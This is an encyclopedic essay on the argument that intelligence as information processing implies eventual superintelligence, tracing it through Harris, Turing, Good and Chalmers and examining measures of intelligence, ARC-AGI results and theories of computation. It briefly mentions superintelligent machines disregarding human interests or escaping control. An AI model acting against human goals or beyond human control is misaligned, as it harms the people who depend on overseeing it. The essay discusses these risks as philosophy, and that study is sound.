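# Intelligence as Information Processing and the Case for Machine Minds Beyond Human Cognition

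## The three-premise argument and its origins

The case for machine minds beyond human cognition is an argument in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) with three premises. The first is that intelligence is information processing in physical systems. On this view, a brain thinks by taking in, storing, transforming and using signals, and something other than a brain could in principle do the same. The second is that people will keep improving the machines that process information. The third is that possible cognition extends far beyond what humans now know. According to the argument, anyone who accepts all three premises should expect people to build superintelligence at some point, a system far more capable than humans on virtually all cognitive tasks.

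The best-known version of the argument is *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk that the American neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016) gave at the TEDSummit conference that June. The parts of the argument go back to the first years of electronic computers.

### Harris's version

Harris argued that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible must find something wrong with one of the three assumptions. The first is that "Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems". Harris thought this was a little more than an assumption, because machines already performed some narrow tasks at a superhuman level, and the brain, which is only atoms, produces general intelligence, the ability to think flexibly across many domains. The second assumption, "We will continue to improve our intelligent machines", rests on how much people want what intelligence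 can provide, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease or a better understanding of the climate. The third is that "we don't stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it, likely". Harris described a line running from a chicken through ordinary people to the mathematician John von Neumann, who is often named as the cleverest person who ever lived, and suggested that it continues far past him.

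*Sam Harris TED Talk*, Davey's (2016) summary for the Future of Life Institute, leaves the word "likely" out of the third assumption. Harris himself kept the hedge. In the second-to-last sentence of his talk, he said that the horizon of cognition "very likely" far exceeds what people currently know, and that anyone who accepts this and the other two assumptions has to admit that "we are in the process of building some sort of god".

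The first premise changes slightly in that sentence, from information processing to "some appropriate computational system". Computation is a narrower notion, the rule-governed transformation of states that represent inputs into states that represent outputs. The argument doesn't need it, because a machine that processed information in some non-computational way would satisfy the premise equally well.

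Earlier in the talk, Harris asked the audience to picture two doors. Behind one, progress in machine intelligence stops permanently, and Harris could think of nothing short of the ruin of civilisation that would cause this. Behind the other, progress continues until machines are smarter than people and start to improve themselves. Harris called this last stage an "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's term for a rapid rise to far above human intelligence. The three assumptions do not include this explosion. They require only that ordinary engineering progress continues, at whatever pace, since "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

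### Turing and Good

The British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, stated the first premise in conditional form in a BBC radio talk in May 1951, which Jones (2004) describes from the surviving transcript in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Turing argued that if real brains are "a sort of machine", then a digital computer with the right program will behave like a brain. The inference depends on universality, the principle that one digital computer, suitably programmed, can replace any rival design of calculating machine. Turing also said that a machine able to think "might think more intelligently than we do", a remark that Wilks (2019) quotes as an early warning in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*.

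Von Neumann had by then come close to the idea of a runaway process. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the forum LessWrong, quotes his 1948 and 1949 lectures on automata that build other automata. He held that an automaton below a critical level of complexity can only produce something simpler than itself, while above that level each one can produce a more complex successor, and the process can become "explosive".

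Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, applied the same pattern to intelligence. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) argues briefly that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sketches a route. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a human baby would mean spending many times more, and getting from there to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would all happen in 1978.

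A widely quoted passage in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. People would then be left far behind, and the first such machine would be the last invention they would ever need to make. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for this event. His essay *Technological Singularity* (1993) includes Good's condition, which many quotations omit, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". It also reproduces Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

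Both of Good's predicted dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. This counts against him as a forecaster, but less against his reasoning, which doesn't include a date.

### Chalmers's three steps

Academic philosophers mostly left Good's argument alone for the next 45 years. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out to state it with its premises in the open, so that an opponent could see exactly what to deny. The philosopher began with three definitions. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which Chalmers also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, a steeper bar than most writers set. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion, and Chalmers qualifies each with the words "absent defeaters":

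1. Before long, someone will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers calls the first premise equivalence, the second extension and the third amplification. He supports equivalence by arguing that the brain's workings could be copied and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. For extension, he relies on methods of building AI that engineers can easily improve. For amplification, he repeats Good's reasoning and makes explicit its key assumption that a gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His time phrases are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

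A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The definition has to be this narrow because if a defeater were anything that stops superintelligence from arriving, the conclusion would be trivially true. Harris includes a similar condition, "unless we are interrupted", but the interruptions he describes are catastrophes, while Chalmers's list also includes people deciding against building such systems. Harris dismissed that possibility by saying "there's no brake to pull", a claim about politics and economics that needs its own evidence.

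Critics soon challenged each of the three premises. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012) summarises the replies that filled two special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is computational, which would undermine the equivalence premise. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the extension premise, arguing that breakthroughs in hardware design are discontinuous and unpredictable, so nobody can count on the next one. Igor Aleksander, also an AI researcher, thought that more intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability, in which case the amplification premise would fail.

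Greenfield's objection is less damaging than it looks because, as Chalmers replies to objections of this kind, the argument does not require an AI to be a computational system. If the brain is a machine that works by some other physical process, engineers might build artificial systems that use the same process. To escape this reply, a critic must hold that the brain is not a mechanical system of any kind. Chalmers, though sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, saw little evidence for a view that strong.

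### How people build such machines

Chalmers listed several ways of reaching human-level AI, and doubted that writing the program by hand would be the one to succeed. The field has since turned to machine learning, and the later stages of the argument use a few machine learning terms.

An algorithm is a list of exact steps that a person or machine can carry out without using judgement, like the rules for long division. A program is an algorithm written out for a computer. The steps can include conditions. In another of the 1951 broadcasts that Jones describes, the mathematician Max Newman gave the example of an instruction to carry on if a certain line of the memory is empty and otherwise to jump to a different instruction. Newman said that the machine obeys in the same sense that a train obeys the points.

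A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that no programmer chose. It consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes the answer to other units.

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. For each of an enormous number of examples, the training algorithm calculates the network's output, measures how far it is from the desired output, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers first train a language model in this way to predict the next fragment of a text, then usually train it further by rewarding good answers. People call the finished network a model. Running the model means giving it a new input and calculating the output, normally with the weights fixed.

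Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. For each fragment of text, a standard language model with a billion weights takes roughly two billion arithmetic operations to run and roughly six billion to train. Developers can improve a model by using more compute, finding better algorithms or collecting better data.

Good's guesses about method have held up far better than his guesses about dates. In 1962 he expected people to train a brain-like network much as they bring up a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. Three years later he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Turing also expected the job to resemble teaching. He saw that although a computer does only what people order it to do, they need not know what will come of their orders. Engineers who train a network can therefore produce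 an ability that they could not have written down.

### The unstated steps

Harris's three assumptions do not yet add up to the conclusion. Written out with the missing steps, the argument is longer:

1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems.
2. *Unstated:* engineers are able to build systems that do the processing intelligence requires.
3. People will keep improving their intelligent machines.
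4. *Unstated:* the improvement does not level off below the human level or close to it.
5. Possible cognition extends far beyond what humans now know.
6. *Unstated:* machines can reach those higher forms of cognition from where engineering starts.
7. So people will eventually build machines whose cognition far exceeds their own.

Brains prove that a physical system can be intelligent, but not that human engineers can build one. Similarly, the Sun proves that matter can sustain nuclear fusion, yet physicists have spent decades trying to build a working fusion power station. Chalmers's equivalence premise addresses whether engineers can build an intelligent system.

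The claim that "any progress is enough" fails if progress levels off below the human level. Suppose that human ability on some task is 100, machines stand at 50, and the current approach has a ceiling at 90. If each year's work closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling, the machines reach 70, then 80, then 85, then 87.5. They improve every year but never reach 90. Harris is right that the pace makes no difference if the ceiling is far above the human level or absent. In 1962, Good considered the possibility that machines might turn out to be "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up, with translations, music and poetry that seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He judged it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, partly because human brains may be held back by physical limits that don't apply to machines. He suggests in a footnote that neurons cannot shrink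 much further without too much noise, and heads cannot grow much larger without making people top-heavy.

A form of cognition can be possible even if no path leads to it. Chalmers considers the chance that humans are at a local maximum, where every small change reduces intelligence even though greater intelligence is possible. He also considers the chance that humans are only clever enough to build machines as intelligent as themselves. He finds neither very plausible in advance. Good had speculated about the second idea, suggesting that a ceiling on machines might last only until specially bred human geniuses worked on the problem. Self-improving machines would be another way past this limit, which is why Good's intelligence explosion keeps coming up in connection with the argument, even though the argument does not formally include it.

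All seven lines also presuppose that one system can be more intelligent than another. Chalmers identifies this as an assumption, while Harris takes it for granted when he draws a line from the chicken to von Neumann.

### What "some sort of god" means

Taken literally, the phrase claims more than Harris's premises support. With the missing steps supplied, they imply machines that exceed human thought by a margin people cannot now picture, but not a being that knows everything or can do anything. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics limit both speed and intelligence, though he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit.

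The conclusion does not imply that the machines would be conscious. Harris speaks of machines that might disregard human interests "whether they're conscious or not", and Chalmers stipulates, for the argument, that intelligence depends only on behaviour. On this view, a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if it had no conscious experience. The premises also include nothing about whether the machines would be benevolent or malicious. Harris's fear depends on an additional claim, that a slight divergence between their goals and human goals could be fatal.

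Good had used religious language half a century before Harris, and more lightly. In 1962 Good wrote that the machines would make an effective *deus ex machina* if their advice was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". By 1965 Good thought that people would probably construct the *deus ex machina* in their own image. This guess applied only to the first ultraintelligent machine. Other machines would design the later ones, and Good declined to guess what principles those designers would use.

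## What intelligence means and how it can be compared across systems

If intelligence is a loose collection of abilities rather than a single quantity, Harris's line from the chicken to von Neumann may have no clear meaning, and the third premise becomes hard to interpret.

### The general factor in human tests

The best evidence that intelligence is a single quantity comes from people. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. People who do well on one part of an intelligence test, such as vocabulary, also tend to do well on other parts, such as arithmetic and rotating shapes in the mind. Spearman explained this pattern by proposing a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every test alongside abilities specific to each one. In this model, the correlation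 between two tests is the product of their correlations with *g*. If vocabulary correlates with *g* at 0.8 and arithmetic at 0.7, the two tests should correlate with each other at 0.56.

Chalmers notes that many researchers place *g* at the core of cognitive ability, but he also cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argues that *g* is an artefact. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had already shown in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. A statistician would find a strong general factor in these scores, even though no single ability produces it.

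Whatever its cause, *g* describes differences among people, whose brains are all built to much the same plan. Other systems need not vary in the same way. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but has no vocabulary. The ranking of animals by intelligence also has exceptions. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, finds seeds months after burying them in thousands of places, which few people could do.

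Language models show something like a general factor, since a model that scores well on one test usually scores well on others. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and no model met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Current models are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

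In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect this to continue. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. They conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks, because today's models already exceed people in many respects. A jagged system has no obvious overall level, so anyone rating it overall must decide how much each task counts.

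### An average over every possible task

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that makes no reference to humans. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far.
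- μ is a task. It consists of an environment that responds to the agent's actions and a rule for handing out rewards.
- E is the set of all computable tasks, meaning all those that a computer with unlimited memory could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that task, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the task, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it.
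- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the task, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, or Legg–Hutter score.

Every agent gets one number, so any two agents can be compared, as Harris's line requires. But the number depends heavily on the weights. For example, a world might have only three tasks, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long.

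| | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Task 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Task 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Average with equal weights | | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Agent A can do only the simplest task, but it still scores higher than agent B. B would score twice as high as A if the tasks had equal weights. The full formula favors simple tasks far more strongly, because a task that takes 20 more bits to describe than another gets about a millionth of the weight.

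The weights depend on the programming language in which the programs are written. Theorists often set this aside because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one general-purpose language to another, so changing the language changes K by at most a constant. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice. It does in the small example, where B wins by 0.7 to 0.125 if the language needs three bits for task 1 and one bit for task 3. They also consider counting only tasks of present or future interest to humans. This would bring the score closer to what people mean by intelligence, but it would require judging which tasks matter.

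An agent that does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, gets the higher total score however anyone weights the tasks. A superintelligence comes close to meeting this condition when compared with humans, since by the usual definition it outperforms them on virtually all cognitive tasks. So people may argue for years about whether a system with uneven abilities has reached human level and still agree about a superintelligent one. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because people with better tools could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

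Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, a weighted average across tasks, and called it AIXI. AIXI treats every computable task as a hypothesis about the one it is facing, and starts by giving simpler hypotheses more probability. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the hypotheses that predicted something else. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses. A specialist program may still do better than AIXI on a particular task.

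Nobody can run AIXI, because it needs the shortest program for each task and no algorithm can find that in general. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or a language model. Computable programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more compute, though the simplest of them need rapidly growing amounts for steady gains. AIXI is therefore the theoretical top of the scale, but it doesn't show where humans stand or how near the top a real machine could get within the limits of physics.

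### No free lunch

Mathematical results called no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general intelligence. The best known, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, implies that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so an algorithm that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

Suppose each of three days is either wet or dry, which makes eight possible histories. A forecaster sees the first two days and predicts the third. One who always expects the third day to be like the second is right in exactly four of the eight histories, and so is one who always expects the opposite. The same is true of any other forecaster, because the third day can be wet or dry after any first two days, and the forecast is right in one of those two cases.

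The result depends on giving all eight histories equal weight. If weather tends to persist, and a history in which the third day matches the second is twice as likely as one in which it doesn't, the first forecaster is right two times in three and the rival one time in three. Equal weights describe a world without regularities, where neither humans nor machines could learn from experience. In a world with structure, some learners do better than others over a very wide range of tasks. The Legg–Hutter score assumes a particular structure by giving simple tasks more weight, so AIXI can beat other agents on average without contradicting any theorem.

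The theorems came up in a public exchange in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder reports that LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because people rarely think of the problems they cannot handle. Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces some specialisation on any finite system, but still considered brains "extremely general". According to Blockchain News, Hassabis compared both brains and large AI models to approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and it can carry out any computation given enough time.

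Much of the disagreement between Hassabis and LeCun is about the word "general". Hassabis was talking about what a system could learn with enough time, memory and data, while LeCun calls a system specialised if it learns most things very inefficiently. A brain can be general in the first sense and specialised in the second. The three-premise argument requires only a machine that outperforms people on the tasks people care about, not a universal one. If anything, LeCun's view of humans supports the third premise, because a narrower human mind leaves more kinds of possible cognition outside it.

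The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) stated the same idea as a law in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*. He held that any program that makes a mind clever in one area will make it stupid in others. On this account, there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and adding transistors or neurons will not produce one. The mind is a collection of specialised programs, "idiot savants" for matters such as spatial relations, contagion or other people's emotions, and it becomes more intelligent by adding new kinds of programs. The hard engineering problems are deciding which program to trust in which situation and translating between programs that store information in different formats. Tooby also rejected the assumption that a more intelligent being knows everything a less intelligent one knows, and more.

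Language models are evidence against part of this. Developers use much the same training procedure to produce a model that translates, writes software and proves theorems, and more compute has brought large gains in all three. A trained network may still contain many specialised parts, so Tooby could be right about what intelligence consists of even if he was wrong about how engineers have to build it. He did not doubt the third premise. He thought evolution had explored only a tiny fraction of possible programs and saw "no limit to how strange their thinking could become".

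### Efficiency in learning new skills

A chess program is one of Tooby's idiot savants, and its skill at chess is poor evidence of how it would handle other tasks. For this reason, the AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two players are equally skilled at chess, the one who needed fewer games to reach that level is more intelligent. By this standard, a developer can make a system more skilled by giving it enough practice data without making it any more intelligent.

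Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The tests assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is.

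Scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks have risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the next winner scored 91.25%. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in May 2026. About four months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9%.

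That figure depends on the software around the model, which testers call the harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
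| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

A gap of 30 points or more makes it unclear which system the test is measuring. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an open model that ran on a single graphics card and was not trained on the test games. The agents tested hypotheses in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code in files. What they learned about a game was in those files and in the text the model was reading, so the "intelligence" belongs to the model and its files together, much as a mathematician's may depend on pencil and paper.

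The number of moves is the most telling result for Chollet's definition because it measures how much experience a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, and the baseline favours them because it leaves out those who gave up. The statement that humans can solve every puzzle describes people as a group, not each person. On the first ARC test, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, although nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one worker.

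Counting moves doesn't measure what a player had learned or inherited before the game. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, while a human player has years of childhood experience and abilities shaped by evolution. Chollet's definition requires correcting for both, but there is no agreed way to do so. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra meets this definition. The games are small and closed, with fixed rules. ARC Prize plans to release its next test, which will measure the ability to invent new ideas, in early 2027.

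### Chalmers's argument without "intelligence"

Because several rival measures of intelligence disagree, a critic can fairly ask which one the argument uses. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci raised this with Chalmers after a talk in New York. In an account on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Pigliucci complained that Chalmers "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++, and argued that nobody can tell these levels apart without a way to measure intelligence. When pressed, Chalmers appealed to "an unspecified quantity 'G'", which Pigliucci thought no better.

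Chalmers's 2010 paper defines the three levels by comparison with humans, but the definitions assume a measure of intelligence. Chalmers admits that the choice of measure can decide whether the argument works. If each generation of machines scores twice as high as the last, the scores might be 2, 4, 8 and 16. On a logarithmic version of the same scale, they would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the proportional gain would shrink with each generation. Both scales rank the machines in the same order, but only the first shows an explosion. Chalmers therefore allows only measures that fit people's intuitive sense of how far apart two minds are.

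The quantity G is a more thorough answer, because it removes the word "intelligence" from the argument. G, which is not the psychologists' *g*, stands for any specific capacity that people can compare between systems, such as the ability to write programs. The argument needs three things:

1. G is self-amplifying, so that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
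2. People can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
3. G correlates with some other capacity H that people care about, at least in the sense that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

To prove this, let δ be the ratio of the first machine's G to the human level, which is greater than 1 by the second assumption. By the first assumption, that machine can create a successor with at least δ times its own G, and the successor can do the same, so after *n* generations G is at least δ^*n* times the human level. If each generation gains 10%, G is more than 100 times the human level after 49 generations. For any level of H, some level of G guarantees it, so H also rises without limit unless one of Chalmers's defeaters prevents it. The process only has to continue until machines far surpass humans.

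Pigliucci's complaint is much weaker against this version. G is unspecified only in the way that *x* is in algebra, so anyone who doubts the argument can substitute a particular capacity and check whether the assumptions hold for it. Harris's argument requires even fewer assumptions, because it does not rely on self-amplification. It works without a single scale of intelligence, as long as machines come to exceed people by a wide margin in one important capacity after another.

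It is an open question which capacities rise together. Chalmers finds it more plausible that G correlates with scientific ability than with happiness, and he suspects that it correlates more closely with the ability to calculate than with wisdom. He loosens the required correlation between G and H in two ways. It has to hold only within some type of system that people can build, not across all possible minds. And G need not correlate with H itself, as long as systems with more G are better at creating systems that have H. For example, a brilliant machine designer might be unhappy but still know how to make a happy machine.

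The evidence from current models is mixed. Faisal reports that the organisers of ARC Prize think the same abilities, such as planning, memory and exploration, explain both success at unfamiliar games and recent AI proofs in mathematics, including one of the Riemann hypothesis. But in Hong's tests, the models with the highest general scores still fell short at the everyday work of a research group.

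## What it means for a physical system to process information

Legg, Hutter and Chollet measure intelligence by what a system achieves or how quickly it learns, and leave open how it works, which is the subject of Harris's first premise. That premise can be true almost by definition or a bold claim about the brain, depending on what "information processing" means.

### Three kinds of information

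The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Andrea Scarantino, in *Computation vs. Information Processing*, separate three notions of information. The engineer Claude Shannon introduced one of them in 1948 to work out how efficiently a channel such as a telephone line can carry messages. Shannon information depends only on how improbable a message was, not on what it means. A message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If one outcome of an experiment has a probability of 0.9999 and the other 0.0001, the likely outcome carries about 0.00014 bits and the unlikely one about 13.3. A string of gibberish carries more Shannon information than the word "avocado" if the gibberish was less likely.

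The other two notions are semantic, meaning that the information is about something. Natural information depends on a physical connection, such as the one between measles and the spots it causes. It cannot be false, because spots carry the information that a patient has measles only if the patient has measles. Non-natural information depends on a convention and can be false. Three rings of the bell on a bus may mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this when the conductor has miscounted. Philosophers often call non-natural information "representation."

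The sentence "I have a toothache" can carry all three kinds of information. It carries Shannon information if the sequence of letters was uncertain beforehand, natural information if it reliably goes with toothaches, and non-natural information because of what the words mean in English. Someone who lies about having a toothache conveys only the non-natural information that they have one.

### Digital, analogue and generic computation

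A digital computation turns strings of digits into other strings of digits according to a general rule. A digit here is any state that the system can reliably distinguish from its other states, such as a hole in a punched card or a voltage within a certain range. An analogue computation works on quantities that vary continuously, usually to solve differential equations, and it can't distinguish values that differ by less than its margin of error.

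It is not obvious which of these a brain does. Neurons communicate largely by spikes, brief electrical pulses that either happen or don't. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts took this as a reason to think brains compute digitally. But much of what matters about spikes seems to be their rate, which varies by degrees. Piccinini and Scarantino leave the question open, and use the term "generic computation" to cover digital, analogue and neural computation. A process is a generic computation if its function is to manipulate something medium-independent according to a rule. "Medium-independent" means that only the differences between states matter, not what the states are made of. Spikes appear to be medium-independent, but food in the stomach isn't, because digestion depends on the food's chemistry.

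Under these definitions, a system can perform digital computation without processing information about anything, as when a computer sorts meaningless strings. A system can also process information without performing digital computation. The converter in a music player does this when it turns digits into a continuous voltage for the loudspeaker, because its output isn't a string of digits. All information processing counts as generic computation, however, because Piccinini and Scarantino deliberately defined that category broadly enough to include it. They regard it as trivial that cognition involves generic computation, but whether it involves digital computation is an open question about brains.

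Harris's change of wording from "information processing" to "computational system" is therefore harmless if he meant generic computation, but it strengthens the premise if he meant digital computation.

Lee defines computation even more narrowly in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*. A process counts only if it works in discrete steps on discrete data, has all its inputs at the start, and ends by delivering its outputs. A brain takes in new input all the time and never finishes, so it does not compute in this sense, and neither does the software that steers a robot. A writer who denies that the brain computes may therefore disagree with Harris only about what "compute" means.

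### Turing machines and the two Church–Turing theses

The mathematics of digital computation begins with the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of instructions. Each instruction tells the head what to write, which way to move and which instruction to use next, depending on the symbol it has just read. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, for example, a machine that starts at the left-hand end needs only two rules:

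1. If the square has a stroke in it, move right.
2. If the square is blank, write a stroke and stop.

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could compute by following a step-by-step procedure. A function here is a rule that pairs each input with an output. The evidence for the thesis is strong. Nobody has found a counterexample, and the very different definitions of computability that Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Turing proposed in the 1930s all cover the same functions. But Turing machines can compute only a tiny minority of all functions, because mathematicians can number the possible lists of instructions for a Turing machine 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there are too many functions to number this way. One function that no Turing machine can compute is the halting function, which pairs each program with the answer to whether it will ever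 stop.

The Church–Turing thesis is about what people can compute by following instructions. Copeland and Shagrir point out in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that Church and Turing had in mind a human clerk working with pencil and paper. Writers sometimes cite the thesis as proof that a computer could do whatever a brain does, but it does not rule out a physical process, in the brain or elsewhere, that no clerk could imitate. *Physical Uncomputability* (2017) describes the inference from the thesis to a computable physical world as faulty, and treats whether the physical world is computable as an open question.

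The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any required accuracy. If it is true, a computer with enough time and memory could calculate what any given brain might do next, because brains are physical. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish modest, bold and super-bold versions. The modest version covers only physical systems that compute, so it applies to brains only if brains are computers. The bold version covers physical processes in general. They say that nobody yet knows whether any of the three is true.

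The known objections to the bold version give little reason to think that brains can't be simulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes an observer who watches a radioactive sample and writes down 1 for each interval in which an atom decays and 0 for each interval in which none does. If decay is truly random and the record goes on forever, the probability that any Turing machine could produce the same sequence is zero. But a computer with a source of random numbers can produce sequences with the same statistics, and no one's intelligence depends on one particular random sequence.

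Quantities with infinitely many decimal places might also make a physical system impossible for a computer to simulate. The digits of a single length could in principle encode the whole halting function, but using them would require measuring the length with unlimited precision. Noise in a brain would obscure all but the first few digits. A brain would be impossible to simulate only if it made reliable use of some uncomputable process, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes it does.

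Neither thesis limits the time or other resources a computation may use. A simulation that took longer than the age of the universe to produce one thought would satisfy the physical thesis but be useless in practice.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. The algorithmic level is the series of steps it takes to get from input to output. The implementation level is the physical machinery. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses these levels to sort arguments about machine minds.

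Suppose two computers each alphabetize a list of 1,000 names. One uses bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring names and swaps any that are out of order. It may need 499,500 comparisons. The other uses merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, and needs fewer than 10,000. The two machines are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. If both used merge sort but one had silicon chips and the other brass gears, they would differ only at the implementation level.

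People who agree that the mind is computational can disagree about which level of description matters. Turing proposed judging a machine by its conversation alone, which is a test at the computational level. Campero and colleagues place Chalmers and Piccinini at the algorithmic level, where it matters how a system arrives at its answers.

### Three readings of the first premise

The claim that intelligence is information processing can mean at least three things:

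- **Simulation:** a computer can calculate what an intelligent system would do.
- **Production:** a system that carries out the right computation is thereby intelligent.
- **Identity:** intelligence is nothing more than a certain kind of computation, in brains as well as in machines.

A process can produce something without being the same thing as what it produces. Friction produces heat, but heat isn't friction, and fires and electric currents produce it too. Similarly, computers might produce intelligence by digital computation while brains produce it in some other way.

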